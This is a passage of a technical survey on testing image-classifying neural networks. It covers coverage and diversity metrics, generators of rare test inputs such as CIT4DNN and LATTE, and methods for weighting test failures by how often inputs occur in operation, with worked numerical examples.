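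They also found that the correlation with errors disappeared without the latent-space attribute. That attribute is part of 400 of the 458 pairs that the four attributes allow, so the method mostly measures coverage of a learned space, with a few named features added. They say their results refute the 2019 claim by Li, Ma and colleagues that coverage doesn't correlate with errors on natural inputs. The refutation is weak because Li and colleagues studied neuron coverage, and a digit lying on its side isn't really a natural input for a digit reader.

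### Who supplies the attributes?

Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that DeepHyperion relies on experts and may be hard to apply to complex inputs. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) left DeepHyperion out of its comparison because the researchers had no ready-made features for their environments and lacked the expertise to design them. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024), which describes the latent-space test generator CIT4DNN, argues that hand-built feature models don't scale to complex datasets.

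Named attributes work better where the data already have them. In a picture with several labels, each label is present or absent, and Guo and colleagues describe LV-CIT, a method that covers combinations of those values. Driving scenes also have a known structure, but a fixed list of attributes suits them poorly because the number of vehicles varies. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each scene as a graph. The nodes are vehicles and other road users, and the edges record which one follows, drives beside or faces another. The paper matches scenes to patterns, such as two cars in one lane with a third alongside, and reports how much of the graphs the patterns cover. This method handles any number of vehicles, but people still have to devise the patterns.

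### Variety as volume

Where nobody can list the attributes, a network trained on other images can describe each picture with numbers, called an *embedding*. *Geometric diversity* measures how widely the embeddings of a test set spread. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the embeddings from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, put one image in each row of a matrix V, and calculated:

$$G(S) = \det(V V^{T})$$

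The score equals the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the images' feature vectors. With two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square with an area of 1, so they score 1. Images at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are more alike. They span a parallelogram with an area of 0.6, so they score 0.36. Two identical images span no area and score 0.

A single duplicate therefore makes the score of a whole test set zero. The score is also zero when there are more images than features, just as three arrows in a plane enclose no volume. To avoid this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues remove duplicates and choose a layer of VGG-16 with enough features. Adding a test can lower the score. For example, the image at (1, 0) scores 1 alone and 0.36 together with the one at (0.8, 0.6).

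The score has no general maximum and depends on the number of images, so it can rank test sets only if they are the same size. *DiffGAN* (2024) uses random subsets of 1,000 images for its comparisons. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), which tests a model that controls electrical stimulation of nerves, averages the score over five random subsets of 200.

### How geometric diversity compares with other scores

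Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked whether three diversity scores respond to variety. They started with sets of 100 images from one class and replaced some with images from other classes, adding one class at a time until all ten were present. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation of the features mostly rose but sometimes dipped. A known weakness of standard deviation is that it can be higher for less varied values. Four images with feature values of 0, 0, 10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5, while the more varied values 0, 3, 7 and 10 have a standard deviation of 3.8.

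The third score, normalised compression distance, estimates how much information images share by compressing them together. Computing it for a set of 100 images took about an hour, and the result stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 whatever the set contained, so the researchers dropped it.

Geometric diversity was three to five times faster to calculate than surprise coverage. The researchers counted faults as clusters of similar errors. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30 cases, while the standard deviation did in only 10.

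This is the best result for any measure in the study, but the correlations are modest. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 for the two digit networks, the clothing network and one of the photograph networks. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of wrong answers, so a more diverse sample seems to contain more kinds of error but not more errors overall.

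The result may also be biased, because VGG-16 features define both the diversity score and, for the most part, the fault clusters. A sample that spreads widely over those features may reach more clusters for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested a related explanation, that diverse samples simply reach more clusters of every kind. They clustered the whole test set, including the images that the networks got right, and found that samples reaching more of these clusters did not reveal more faults in any of eight cases. This makes the explanation less likely, but a fairer test would define the faults with a different network.

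### Clusters and concepts

The same check gives poor results for a simpler measure, which clusters all the inputs and counts the clusters that the tests reach. Kim and colleagues tried such a measure and found that 40 images, one per cluster, represented a full test set's diversity. This is useful for choosing a small sample, but the measure can't distinguish those 40 images from thousands. *TopoMap* (2025) also groups inputs by their embeddings and aims for groups that people would recognise as distinct. It needs no hand-picked features, but the groups depend on the embedding and the clustering method.

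A newer score gives the features names again. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, use models such as CLIP, which place pictures and phrases in one shared space so that a photograph lies near its description. They take a long list of visual concepts, find the ten closest to each image, and calculate the entropy of the concepts over the set:

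$$\text{CBD} = -\sum_{j} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here p_j is concept j's share of all concept occurrences. If four concepts each occur twice, the score is 2. If one occurs five times and the other three once each, it is 1.5. The score correlated strongly with geometric diversity and was about 2.5 to 35 times faster to calculate.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used it, together with a measure of the network's uncertainty, to choose images for labelling and retraining. On ImageNet, accuracy improved by 38% on average, 5.7 percentage points more than with the next best method. This is good evidence for choosing training images this way, but it is of little help in judging whether a test set is adequate. Entropy is also highest when all concepts are equally common, so a test set that matches operation will usually score below the maximum.

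### Nearest-neighbour coverage

Geometric diversity is high for varied images even if the network will never meet anything like them. Nearest-neighbour coverage avoids this by comparing one set with a reference set. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* to judge image generators by comparing generated images with a reference set of real ones.

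The method draws a ball around each reference point X_i. Its radius is the distance to the point's k-th nearest neighbour within the reference set, so balls are small where reference points are dense and large where they are sparse. Coverage is the share of the N balls that contain at least one of the M judged points Y_j:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{some } Y_j \text{ lies in ball } i\}$$

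Its companion, *density*, counts how many balls each judged point lies in and divides the total by kM:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{Y_j \text{ lies in ball } i\}$$

In one example, five reference points lie on a line at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 12, the tests are at 1.5, 2.5 and 9, and k = 1.

| Reference point | Distance to its nearest neighbour | Ball | Tests inside |
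|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 to 5 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 4 to 6 | none |
| 12 | 7 | 5 to 19 | 9 |

Three of the five balls contain a test, so coverage is 60%. Adding up the number of balls each test lies in gives four, and dividing by the three tests gives a density of 4/3, or about 1.33. Adding a test at 4.5 would raise coverage to 100%. Adding one at 30 instead would leave coverage at 60% and lower density to 1, because that test would lie in no ball.

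With a fixed reference set, coverage meets all three of Kim and colleagues' requirements, because extra tests never lower it, the order of the tests doesn't matter, and its maximum is 100%. Density does not meet all three, because it can exceed 1 and can fall when tests are added. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) adds that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows, although it can still be used to compare sets of equal size.

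Naeem and colleagues also worked out what coverage to expect when both sets come from the same distribution. A reference point is uncovered if its k nearest neighbours, counting both sets together, all belong to the reference set. Every ordering is equally likely, so the expected coverage is approximately:

$$1 - \left(\frac{N}{N+M}\right)^{k}$$

Expected coverage doesn't depend on the dimension or shape of the distribution. With 10,000 points in each set and k = 5, it is 96.9%. It falls to 38% with 1,000 tests and about 5% with 100. A low score may therefore mean only that the test set is small.

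### A log of operational inputs as the reference

A tester could use inputs recorded in operation as the reference set. This is an inference from the definition, and Naeem and colleagues did not try it. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (2026) uses real test images as the reference, but for evaluating small synthetic training sets. Mühlenstädt and Bause come closer by suggesting that an embedding of traffic scenes be used to check whether scenes from the CARLA simulator cover the real road scenes in the Argoverse 2.0 dataset.

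The tester would embed the log and the tests with the same network, draw the balls around the logged inputs, and count the balls that contain a test. The log would not need labels. Each uncovered ball is centered on a recorded image, so the tester can look at what is missing, whereas a missing combination in a latent space is only a set of coordinates.

Unlike the coverage criteria in the earlier sections, this score takes account of how common inputs are, because every logged input counts once. Suppose a log has 9,000 day images and 1,000 night images, k is 5, and day and night are far apart in the embedding. If the tests are otherwise random, the formula gives these scores for the three test sets of 1,000 images from the first section:

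| Test set | Expected nearest-neighbour coverage |
|---|---|
| 900 day, 100 night | 38% |
| 500 day, 500 night | 30% |
| 1,000 night | 10% |

No other split of 1,000 images would score higher than 90:10, so under these assumptions the score favours a representative test set. The differences between splits shrink as test sets grow. With 10,000 images, an even split scores 90% and a matching split scores 97%. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) identifies the same weakness for image generators. A few points can cover a dense region by lying in many balls, and adding more points there may not change the score.

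The same paper warns that outliers create oversized balls. In the example on a line, the ball around the outlying point at 12 has a radius of 7, while the other four have a radius of 1, so a test at 9 covers the outlier. If a log contains a single image of fog, its ball extends to the fifth-nearest image, which shows no fog, and a test without fog may fall inside. Naeem and colleagues found that one outlier hardly changed the overall score, but a tester who cares about fog would wrongly conclude that the tests include it.

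Video causes the opposite problem. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a log of every frame would have tiny balls that hardly any test input would fall inside. The tester would have to thin out the log first, and the score would depend on how many frames they removed.

### Comparing the three approaches

| | Named features | Geometric diversity | Nearest-neighbour coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
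| Who chooses the features | People | A network trained on other images | A network, while the tester chooses the reference set |
| Main cost | Human time to define and score features | Seconds for a few hundred images | Distances between all reference points, calculated once |
| Effect of a different embedding | None, unless an attribute is learned | Can change which test set ranks higher | Can change the score greatly |
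| Images without labelled attributes | Only if a formula can measure the attribute | Yes | Yes |

Naeem and colleagues showed that coverage scores can depend heavily on the embedding. They turned generated recordings of spoken digits into images and scored them twice. Coverage was 0.02 with a VGG-16 trained on photographs and 0.65 with an untrained VGG-16 that had random weights. The researchers considered the higher score more sensible because the recordings included many different digits. For ordinary photographs, scores from the two kinds of embedding followed similar trends. A tester whose images look unlike photographs, such as X-rays or radar scans, should therefore calculate the score with more than one embedding before relying on it.

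## Do failures lie among rare inputs, and can tests be aimed there?

A test set that matches the inputs met in operation contains few rare ones. Networks may well fail more often on rare inputs, because their training data also contain few of them. In 2024 Dola and colleagues built CIT4DNN, a tool that generates rare inputs, and used it to check whether they do. They were motivated by cases like a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky.

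IDC measures which combinations of latent intervals a test set covers, while CIT4DNN generates images that cover every combination, either in most of the latent space or only in an improbable part of it.

### Building tests in a thin shell

The tool defines rarity by distance from the centre of a VAE's latent space. Most codes lie at an intermediate distance, so a code is rare if it is much closer or much farther away. The tester chooses a band of probability, and the tool converts it into distances.

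The paper's example has two latent dimensions, each with four equally probable intervals that meet at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. It takes the codes outside the middle 97% of distances but inside the middle 99%. Half of these codes lie in a thin ring between 2.898 and 3.255 from the centre. (The other half lie in a tiny ring close to the centre, which the tool handles separately.) CIT4DNN then works in four steps:

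1. It finds the interval combinations that the ring reaches. The intervals divide the plane into 16 rectangles. The four in the middle extend only 0.95 from the centre, so the ring misses them and 12 remain.
2. It builds a *covering array*, a table whose rows each assign one interval to every dimension. Together the rows must include every required combination. With t = 1, every interval of each dimension has to appear once, and the tool produces six rows. (Dola and colleagues write that six are required, but four of the rows they list already include every interval.)
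3. It picks a random point in each row's rectangle. One point fell short of the ring, so a constraint solver looked for a replacement whose squared coordinates add up to between 8.4 and 10.6. It found 0.04 and 9, which gives the point (−0.2, 3).
4. The VAE's decoder turns each point into an image.

In the main experiments, the tool used 20 intervals and t = 3, so its tests cover all feasible three-way combinations in the chosen region by construction. The rows depend only on the settings and the number of dimensions, so a tester can reuse them for another image collection. Shuffling the columns gives a new set of tests with almost no extra computation.

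### Failure rates by region

Dola and colleagues ran the tool on five image collections, including runway pictures for steering an aircraft on the ground and road pictures from a driving simulator. They counted a fault whenever two networks trained for the same task disagreed. For the runway and road pictures, disagreeing meant predicting angles with opposite signs that differed by more than 5% of the range in the test data.

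The table gives the average counts over ten runs for three regions. The common region holds the middle 99% of codes, the near tail the next 0.99%, and the far tail a further 0.0099%. In the nine-dimensional latent space used for MNIST, the common region lies between 1.3 and 4.9 from the centre, and the outer part of the far tail lies between about 6.0 and 6.8.

| Images | Common region | Near tail | Far tail |
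|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 1,792 of 15,825 (11.3%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,659 of 18,227 (25.6%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |
| SVHN house numbers | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 6,492 of 29,711 (21.9%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) |
| Runways | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,480 of 15,171 (16.3%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) |
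| Simulated driving | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,503 of 26,056 (5.8%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) |

The researchers conclude that the fault rate rises as inputs become less probable. It did so in four of the five collections. From the common region to the far tail, the rate almost quadrupled on digits, rose by about a third on house numbers and runways and by a tenth on clothing, and did not rise on driving images.

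Some of the rise may come from unrealistic images rather than faults in the networks, since two networks can disagree about an unreadable image without either being wrong. If the codes follow the bell curve, about 6 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and one of the 9,800 driving images lie in the far tail, so the decoder has almost nothing to learn from there and has to extrapolate. Dola and colleagues checked realism only for the common region, and they expect images from too far out to stop resembling the training data. The far-tail digits did vary more in brightness, orientation and number of strokes than the common ones, but that doesn't show that people can read them.

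An experiment by Merabishvili and colleagues gives some evidence against looking for failures far from the centre of the latent space. Their method pulls latent codes towards the average, then searches from each code for an image that the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, it needed 275 starting codes without the pull to find 13 faults on images that people accepted as valid. With the strongest pull they tried, it needed 118 codes to find 16. The pull also helped on MNIST, but showed no clear trend on FashionMNIST. The numbers are small, and a search that moves towards another class does not count failures by region, but the results suggest that codes near the average can be good places to start looking.

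### What the tail adds to the failure rate

A region adds its probability times its failure rate to the overall failure rate. For MNIST, the figures in the table give:

| Region | Probability | Failure rate | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 5.24% | 5.19 |
| Near tail | 0.99% | 11.3% | 0.11 |
| Far tail | 0.0099% | 19.6% | 0.002 |

About one failure in 2,700 comes from the far tail. Fixing all of these failures would lower the overall failure rate from 5.301% to 5.299%. Even if every input in the far tail caused a failure, the tail would contribute less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. A tester who wants to lower that rate should therefore work on the common region, even though a test in the far tail is almost four times as likely to find a failure.

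The 5.2% disagreement rate on CIT4DNN's common images is a poor estimate of how often either digit network fails. The networks got 0.95% and 1.47% of the real MNIST test images wrong. At least one is wrong whenever they disagree, so they can disagree on at most 2.4% of those images, which is less than half of 5.2%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 14.2% for clothing, where the networks disagreed on 24.4% of the generated images, and 8.3% for house numbers, where they disagreed on 18.6%.

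The gap probably has two causes. The generated images may be blurrier or more ambiguous than real ones, and a covering array isn't a random sample, because the algorithm chooses each row to include combinations that earlier rows lack. In the tail, the solver adds another distortion because it returns any point that meets the constraints, whether or not it is typical. Counting disagreements can also miss errors, because two networks that make the same mistake agree.

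The far tail's contribution still can't exceed its probability. But that probability comes from the VAE's model of the training data, and the tail matters more if unusual inputs are more common in operation than the model predicts.

### When the tail is still worth testing

The failure rate counts every error equally, although some do far more harm than others. At the MNIST rates, failures in the far tail would cause as much total harm as those in the common region if each did about 2,700 times as much damage. Such a large difference is unlikely for a digit reader but quite possible for a car, where one error causes needless braking and another a fatal crash. Rare inputs also occur often in a busy system. A system that handles a million inputs a day would receive about 99 from the far tail and, at the same rates, fail on 19 of them.

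However, an input's distance from the centre of a latent space doesn't measure how dangerous a failure on it would be. A digit far from the centre is just unusual handwriting. A white lorry against a bright sky might have a code near the centre if the VAE mostly encodes the shape of the road. A tester who cares about severity has to specify the dangerous situations and generate images of them.

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates test images from written requirements, for example that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres in front of it in the same lane. It selects training images that meet the requirement's condition and uses them to adapt Flux, a large text-to-image model, to generate more such scenes. The rest of the requirement determines whether the network's output is acceptable, so the method doesn't need a second network for comparison.

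Mozumder and colleagues also use this method for rare inputs. Their requirements for digits and faces combine two features that seldom occur together, such as a very thick 7 or a bald person with glasses. Most of these combinations appear in under 1% of the images. Because each requirement names its features, a tester can count how often the combination occurs in a labelled collection or a log. The method needs some examples to learn from, so in this form it can't be used for a combination absent from the training data. In the per-requirement version, developers also have to adapt a separate model for each requirement.

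### Comparisons with random sampling and SINVAD

Random sampling is a reasonable way to cover the common region but is very slow to find the tail. On MNIST, CIT4DNN covered every three-way combination in the common region with about 14,600 tests in 15 seconds, while random sampling needed about 100,000 tests and 137 seconds. In the far tail, CIT4DNN needed 16,100 tests and 74 seconds, while random sampling covered 88% of the combinations in an hour, drawing 1.5 billion codes of which 158,000 were in the tail. On the other four datasets, random sampling covered between 85% and 97% in an hour.

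The random method was weaker than it had to be because it drew codes from the whole space and discarded those outside the tail. The bell curve is the same in every direction, so a tester can put every code in the tail by choosing a random direction and then drawing a distance from the part of the distribution that belongs to the tail. This would probably still take more tests than a covering array to reach full coverage, but it produces a random sample of the tail, which a tester could use to estimate the failure rate there.

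The other comparison was with *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020), a tool that searches for failures directly. It encodes a real image with a VAE and makes a population of slightly altered codes. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly combines and alters the best codes, which are those closest to the original whose decoded images change the network's answer. Another version looks for images on which two networks disagree. In a similar search for images with a chosen level of surprise, working directly on pixels produced something like static, while working on latent codes produced shapes that resembled digits.

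Kang and colleagues showed that such searches can detect a training fault early. They mixed up the labels of 0s and 1s in a growing share of the training data. Searches succeeded more often in getting one digit classified as the other well before the network's error rate rose on the standard test images. Many of the generated images are ambiguous, however, such as one that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9. In the human study by Riccio and Tonella, people recognised SINVAD's MNIST images as digits, but only 58% of the images still showed the original digit.

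Dola and colleagues ran SINVAD and CIT4DNN for up to five hours on three collections. CIT4DNN finished in under 15 minutes, while SINVAD always reached the time limit. In the common region, CIT4DNN reached about five times as much coverage as SINVAD and found more faults on two of the three collections. On MNIST, SINVAD found 842 faults and CIT4DNN 671, but a run with two shuffled versions of the covering array found 1,339 in 50 seconds. In the near tail, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many faults as SINVAD. This is expected, because SINVAD tries to stay close to real images, few of which lie in the tail.

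### How well the generator matches the real images

Full coverage of a latent space is of little use if the decoder can't produce the images that the network will meet. Dola and colleagues used nearest-neighbour coverage to measure how well a generator produces such images. A perfect generator would score about 97% if it made as many images as the test set contains.

| Images | Basic VAE | Two-stage VAE used by CIT4DNN |
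|---|---|---|
| Runways | 0.3% | 90% |
| SVHN house numbers | 45% | 77% |
| MNIST digits | 15% | 75% |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 32% | 57% |
| Simulated driving | 6% | 27% |

The VAE produced nothing similar to almost three-quarters of the driving images, although CIT4DNN reports 100% latent coverage for them. This may be because the driving images are 160 × 320 pixels, compared with 16 × 32 for the runway images, and the VAE had far fewer driving images to learn from. The fault rate on driving images may not have risen in the tail because the decoder turned unusual codes into ordinary roads, so the networks were not tested on rare images.

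CIT4DNN's images were as realistic as random samples from the same VAE. The covering array therefore does not reduce image quality, but the quality cannot be better than the VAE's.

### Newer generators

Diffusion models make much better pictures of complex scenes than VAEs. In the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, a classifier recognised 87 of 100 teddy bears from a diffusion model but only 14 of 100 from a VAE. But putting a diffusion model into CIT4DNN would be difficult. The one in the benchmark starts from 16,384 random numbers, which with 20 intervals each would give almost six quadrillion three-way combinations. With so many dimensions, distance from the centre is no longer a useful measure of rarity, because nearly all codes lie about equally far out. The far tail would begin only about 2% farther out than the average code. Each image also takes one to two seconds to generate, compared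 with a few thousandths of a second for most of the VAEs.

Recent diffusion-based tools mostly search for failures rather than try to cover a space. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that attaches a small trainable network to an unchanged diffusion model. For each test, HyNeA generates an image from random noise and then adjusts the small network over up to 2,500 steps. The adjustments push the tested network towards a chosen wrong answer while keeping the image close to the first version.

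Weissl and colleagues used HyNeA to generate images for testing three ImageNet classifiers (on ten classes), a network that labels features of faces, and an object detector for street scenes. They report that it found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than two earlier generators in a similar time, and that people rated its images as up to 90% more realistic. This is good evidence that testers can find believable failures in complex images, but it doesn't show whether those failures are rare, because HyNeA stops at any image that produces the chosen error and never estimates how likely that image is.

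The newest method, LATTE, comes from *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, a paper from June 2026. It looks for failures between classes. LATTE encodes a real image, such as an 8, and an "anchor" image from another class, such as a 9. It then moves the 8's code three-tenths of the way towards the 9's, replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned list of codes, and decodes it. It repeats this with many anchors and needs no feedback from the tested network. With 10,000 tests per tool, two networks disagreed on this many:

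| Images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN house numbers | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

LATTE's rate on digits, almost 28%, is higher than the 19.6% that Dola and colleagues found in the far tail with networks of the same two designs. Disagreements may be easier to find between classes than far from the centre. But people may also struggle to read a digit that is three-tenths of the way from an 8 to a 9, and the LATTE researchers used another neural network, not human judges, to measure closeness to the original. Moving farther towards the anchor produced more failures but less similar images, so the number of failures depends partly on the step size the tester chooses. Each tool also used its own generative model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the search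 strategy.

The paper cautions that a changed answer is not necessarily an error. LATTE also has no bell curve over its codes, so a tester can't multiply its failure rate by a probability as in the MNIST calculation.

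## How are test results weighted by how often inputs occur?

A region's failure rate times its probability gives its contribution to the overall failure rate, as in the calculation for the far tail of MNIST. This works for any division of the inputs into cells that do not overlap:

$$\text{operational failure rate} = \sum_i p_i \lambda_i$$

Here p_i is the probability that an input in operation falls in cell i, and λ_i is the network's failure rate on the inputs in that cell. Bensalem and colleagues' sum over single inputs is the special case with one input per cell.

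Testers seldom collect tests in the proportions p_i, and importance weighting corrects for this. Let q_i be the share of the tests that fall in cell i. Multiplying and dividing each term by q_i doesn't change the sum:

$$\sum_i p_i \lambda_i = \sum_i q_i \cdot \frac{p_i}{q_i} \cdot \lambda_i$$

The right-hand side is an average over the tests in which each error counts p_i/q_i times instead of once. That ratio is the *importance weight*. For n tests with weights w_j, where z_j is 1 if the network got test j wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

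$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j z_j$$

### Weighting the day and night tests

The car's camera network from the first section makes errors on 1% of day images and 10% of night images, and 90% of the images it meets in operation are day images. Without weights, a test set of 500 day images and 500 night images gives an error rate of 5.5%.

| | Tests | Share of tests | Share in operation | Weight | Errors | Weighted errors |
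|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Night | 500 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |

The weighted errors add up to 19 in 1,000 tests, which gives the true rate of 1.9%. The all-night test set gives an estimate of only 1.0%, because its 100 errors have a weight of 0.1 each and it has none of the day images that contribute the other 0.9 points. Weighting therefore needs at least some tests in every cell that matters.

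Uneven weights usually make an estimate less precise, because a few tests then determine most of it. The *effective sample size* expresses the loss as an equivalent number of random operational inputs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{500 \times 1.8^2 + 500 \times 0.2^2} \approx 610$$

By this formula, the 1,000 weighted tests are worth about 610 random ones, because half of the tests carry 90% of the weight. But the formula contains no failure rates, and it is exact only if the network fails equally often on both kinds of image. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, does depend on the failure rates:

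| Day and night tests | Effective sample size | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 1,000 | 0.42 points |
| 750 and 250 | 893 | 0.38 points |
| 500 and 500 | 610 | 0.42 points |
| 100 and 900 | 123 | 0.90 points |

The even split is as precise as the 90:10 split, despite its lower effective sample size, because it includes more night images, which reduces the uncertainty about the kind of image on which the network fails more often. A very low effective sample size is still a useful warning, as the last row shows.

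The 750:250 split is close to the best possible. It follows the statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule of sampling each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 1,300 random operational inputs, but the tester has to guess the failure rates before testing.

### Errors in the weights

If night images make up 20% of those in operation, because customers drive later than the engineers assumed, the true failure rate is 2.8%, but the weighted estimate is still 1.9%. Even with 500,000 images of each kind, the estimate would still be 1.9%, and its tiny standard error would make it look trustworthy. Each percentage point of error in the night share moves the estimate by 0.09 points, so a five-point error shifts it by about as much as the random error from 1,000 tests.

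Weights also don't correct the proportions within a cell, so they wouldn't help the tester from the first section who collected night images only on lit streets. Separate cells for lit and unlit roads would help, but the tester would need to know how common each is and have tests from both. Each further division adds another probability to estimate.

### Thousands of small cells

For most images, there is no list of the kinds that occur and how often each one does. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, instead divided the input space into many tiny cells. For each cell, they estimated how likely an input is to fall in it and how often the classifier fails there.

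Their cells have to be small enough for all the inputs in one cell to share a right answer. They rely on an observation about image collections, that images with different labels are always at least some distance 2r apart. In earlier work by other researchers, r was usually three to seven times as large as the changes that robustness studies make to images. Zhao and colleagues estimated r from the smallest distance between differently labelled examples and made the cells slightly smaller. They then calculated the failure rate in three steps:

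1. They estimated how densely the inputs lie around each cell's centre by kernel density estimation, the method behind likelihood-based surprise, and multiplied the density by the cell's volume to get its probability.
2. They drew random points within each cell and counted the share that the network got wrong. This is a robustness estimate, because it measures how the network responds to small changes.
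3. They multiplied the two numbers for each cell and added up the products.

For example, suppose a cell in a two-dimensional space has sides of 0.004 and the density at its centre is 2. Its probability is 2 × 0.004², or 0.000032. If the network errs on 3 of 100 random points in the cell, the cell adds about one failure per million inputs to the total.

To count the network's errors in a cell, the tester needs to know the correct answer there. Labelled examples in the cell provide it. When their labels conflicted, Zhao and colleagues cautiously set the cell's failure rate to 100%. For a cell with no labelled examples, they used the network's most common answer there, assuming that the network does better than guessing in every cell.

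They also calculated an upper confidence bound, using the variance of the sum:

$$\text{Var}(\lambda) = \sum_i \left( E[\lambda_i]^2\,\text{Var}(p_i) + E[p_i]^2\,\text{Var}(\lambda_i) + \text{Var}(p_i)\,\text{Var}(\lambda_i) \right)$$

This formula requires the estimates for different cells to be independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The estimates in their main example are clearly not independent. The bell curves in the density estimate have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells get almost the same density and share the same errors. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the formula gives.

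### What the case studies found

The main example came from a public challenge by the railway technology company Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 250 × 250 cells. They also used two artificial datasets of the same kind, one with sparse and one with dense training data, and two image datasets.

| Data | Error on the test set | Average failure rate of the cells | Estimate weighted by probability |
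|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the Siemens example, the two classes meet near the middle of the square, where the network makes most of its errors and where inputs are also most common. Weighting therefore raises the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.49%. On the digits, weighting lowers it from 10.7% to 3.7%, so the more probable cells must have failed less often.

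On the sparse data, the plain test error is almost ten times as high as the cell-based estimate. The method assumes that the available data are a random sample of operation, and under that assumption the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower cell-based rates to the robustness of these networks. But the method takes the network's own vote as the correct answer in an empty cell, so if the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the cell counts as free of failures. This probably explains much of the gap, which is largest where the data are sparse and smallest where they are dense.

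The published confidence bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens example, the estimate is 0.4891%, the stated variance is 0.000004 and the upper 97.5% bound is 0.4899%. That variance gives a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, which would put the upper bound at about 0.88%. Either the stated variances are standard deviations or the bounds are wrong.

Images have too many dimensions for a complete grid, so the researchers divided a VAE's latent space into cells and kept only the most probable ones, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. They then measured robustness around the corresponding images in pixel space. At the published speeds, this took about 20 hours of computation for the digits and 43 for the photographs. The digit cells have sides of 0.1 in eight dimensions, so if the codes followed the VAE's normal prior, the 170,000 most probable cells would contain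 only about a millionth of the probability. The codes may be much more concentrated than that, but the estimate depends heavily on what happens outside the chosen cells. It is also subject to the weaknesses of density estimates for images.

Zhao and colleagues suggest either assuming the worst for the cells they leave out or using the average of the tested cells. They also note that random changes within a cell should resemble natural variation, such as changes in lighting, but they used uniform random changes. Their method is more useful for making these assumptions explicit than for certifying an image classifier.

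### Looking for failures that are likely to occur

Engineers can't tell from an estimated failure rate which failures to fix. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed searching for adversarial examples that are relatively likely to occur in operation. They warned that other search methods use much of the testing budget on examples that users will hardly ever meet.

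Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, developed this into a method called HDA, which first chooses which images to start from and then decides how to change them.

The starting images, or seeds, should be both common and fragile. HDA estimates how common an image is from its features, using a generative model of the training data. It estimates fragility from quick indicators that correlate with robustness, since measuring robustness properly around every image would take too long. The sum over cells explains why both matter:

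| Region | Probability | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and sturdy | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001 points |
| Rare and fragile | 0.01% | 50% | 0.005 points |
| Fairly common and fairly fragile | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025 points |

In this made-up example, searching for the highest failure rate would lead to the second region, and searching for the most common inputs would lead to the first, but the third contributes most to failures in operation.

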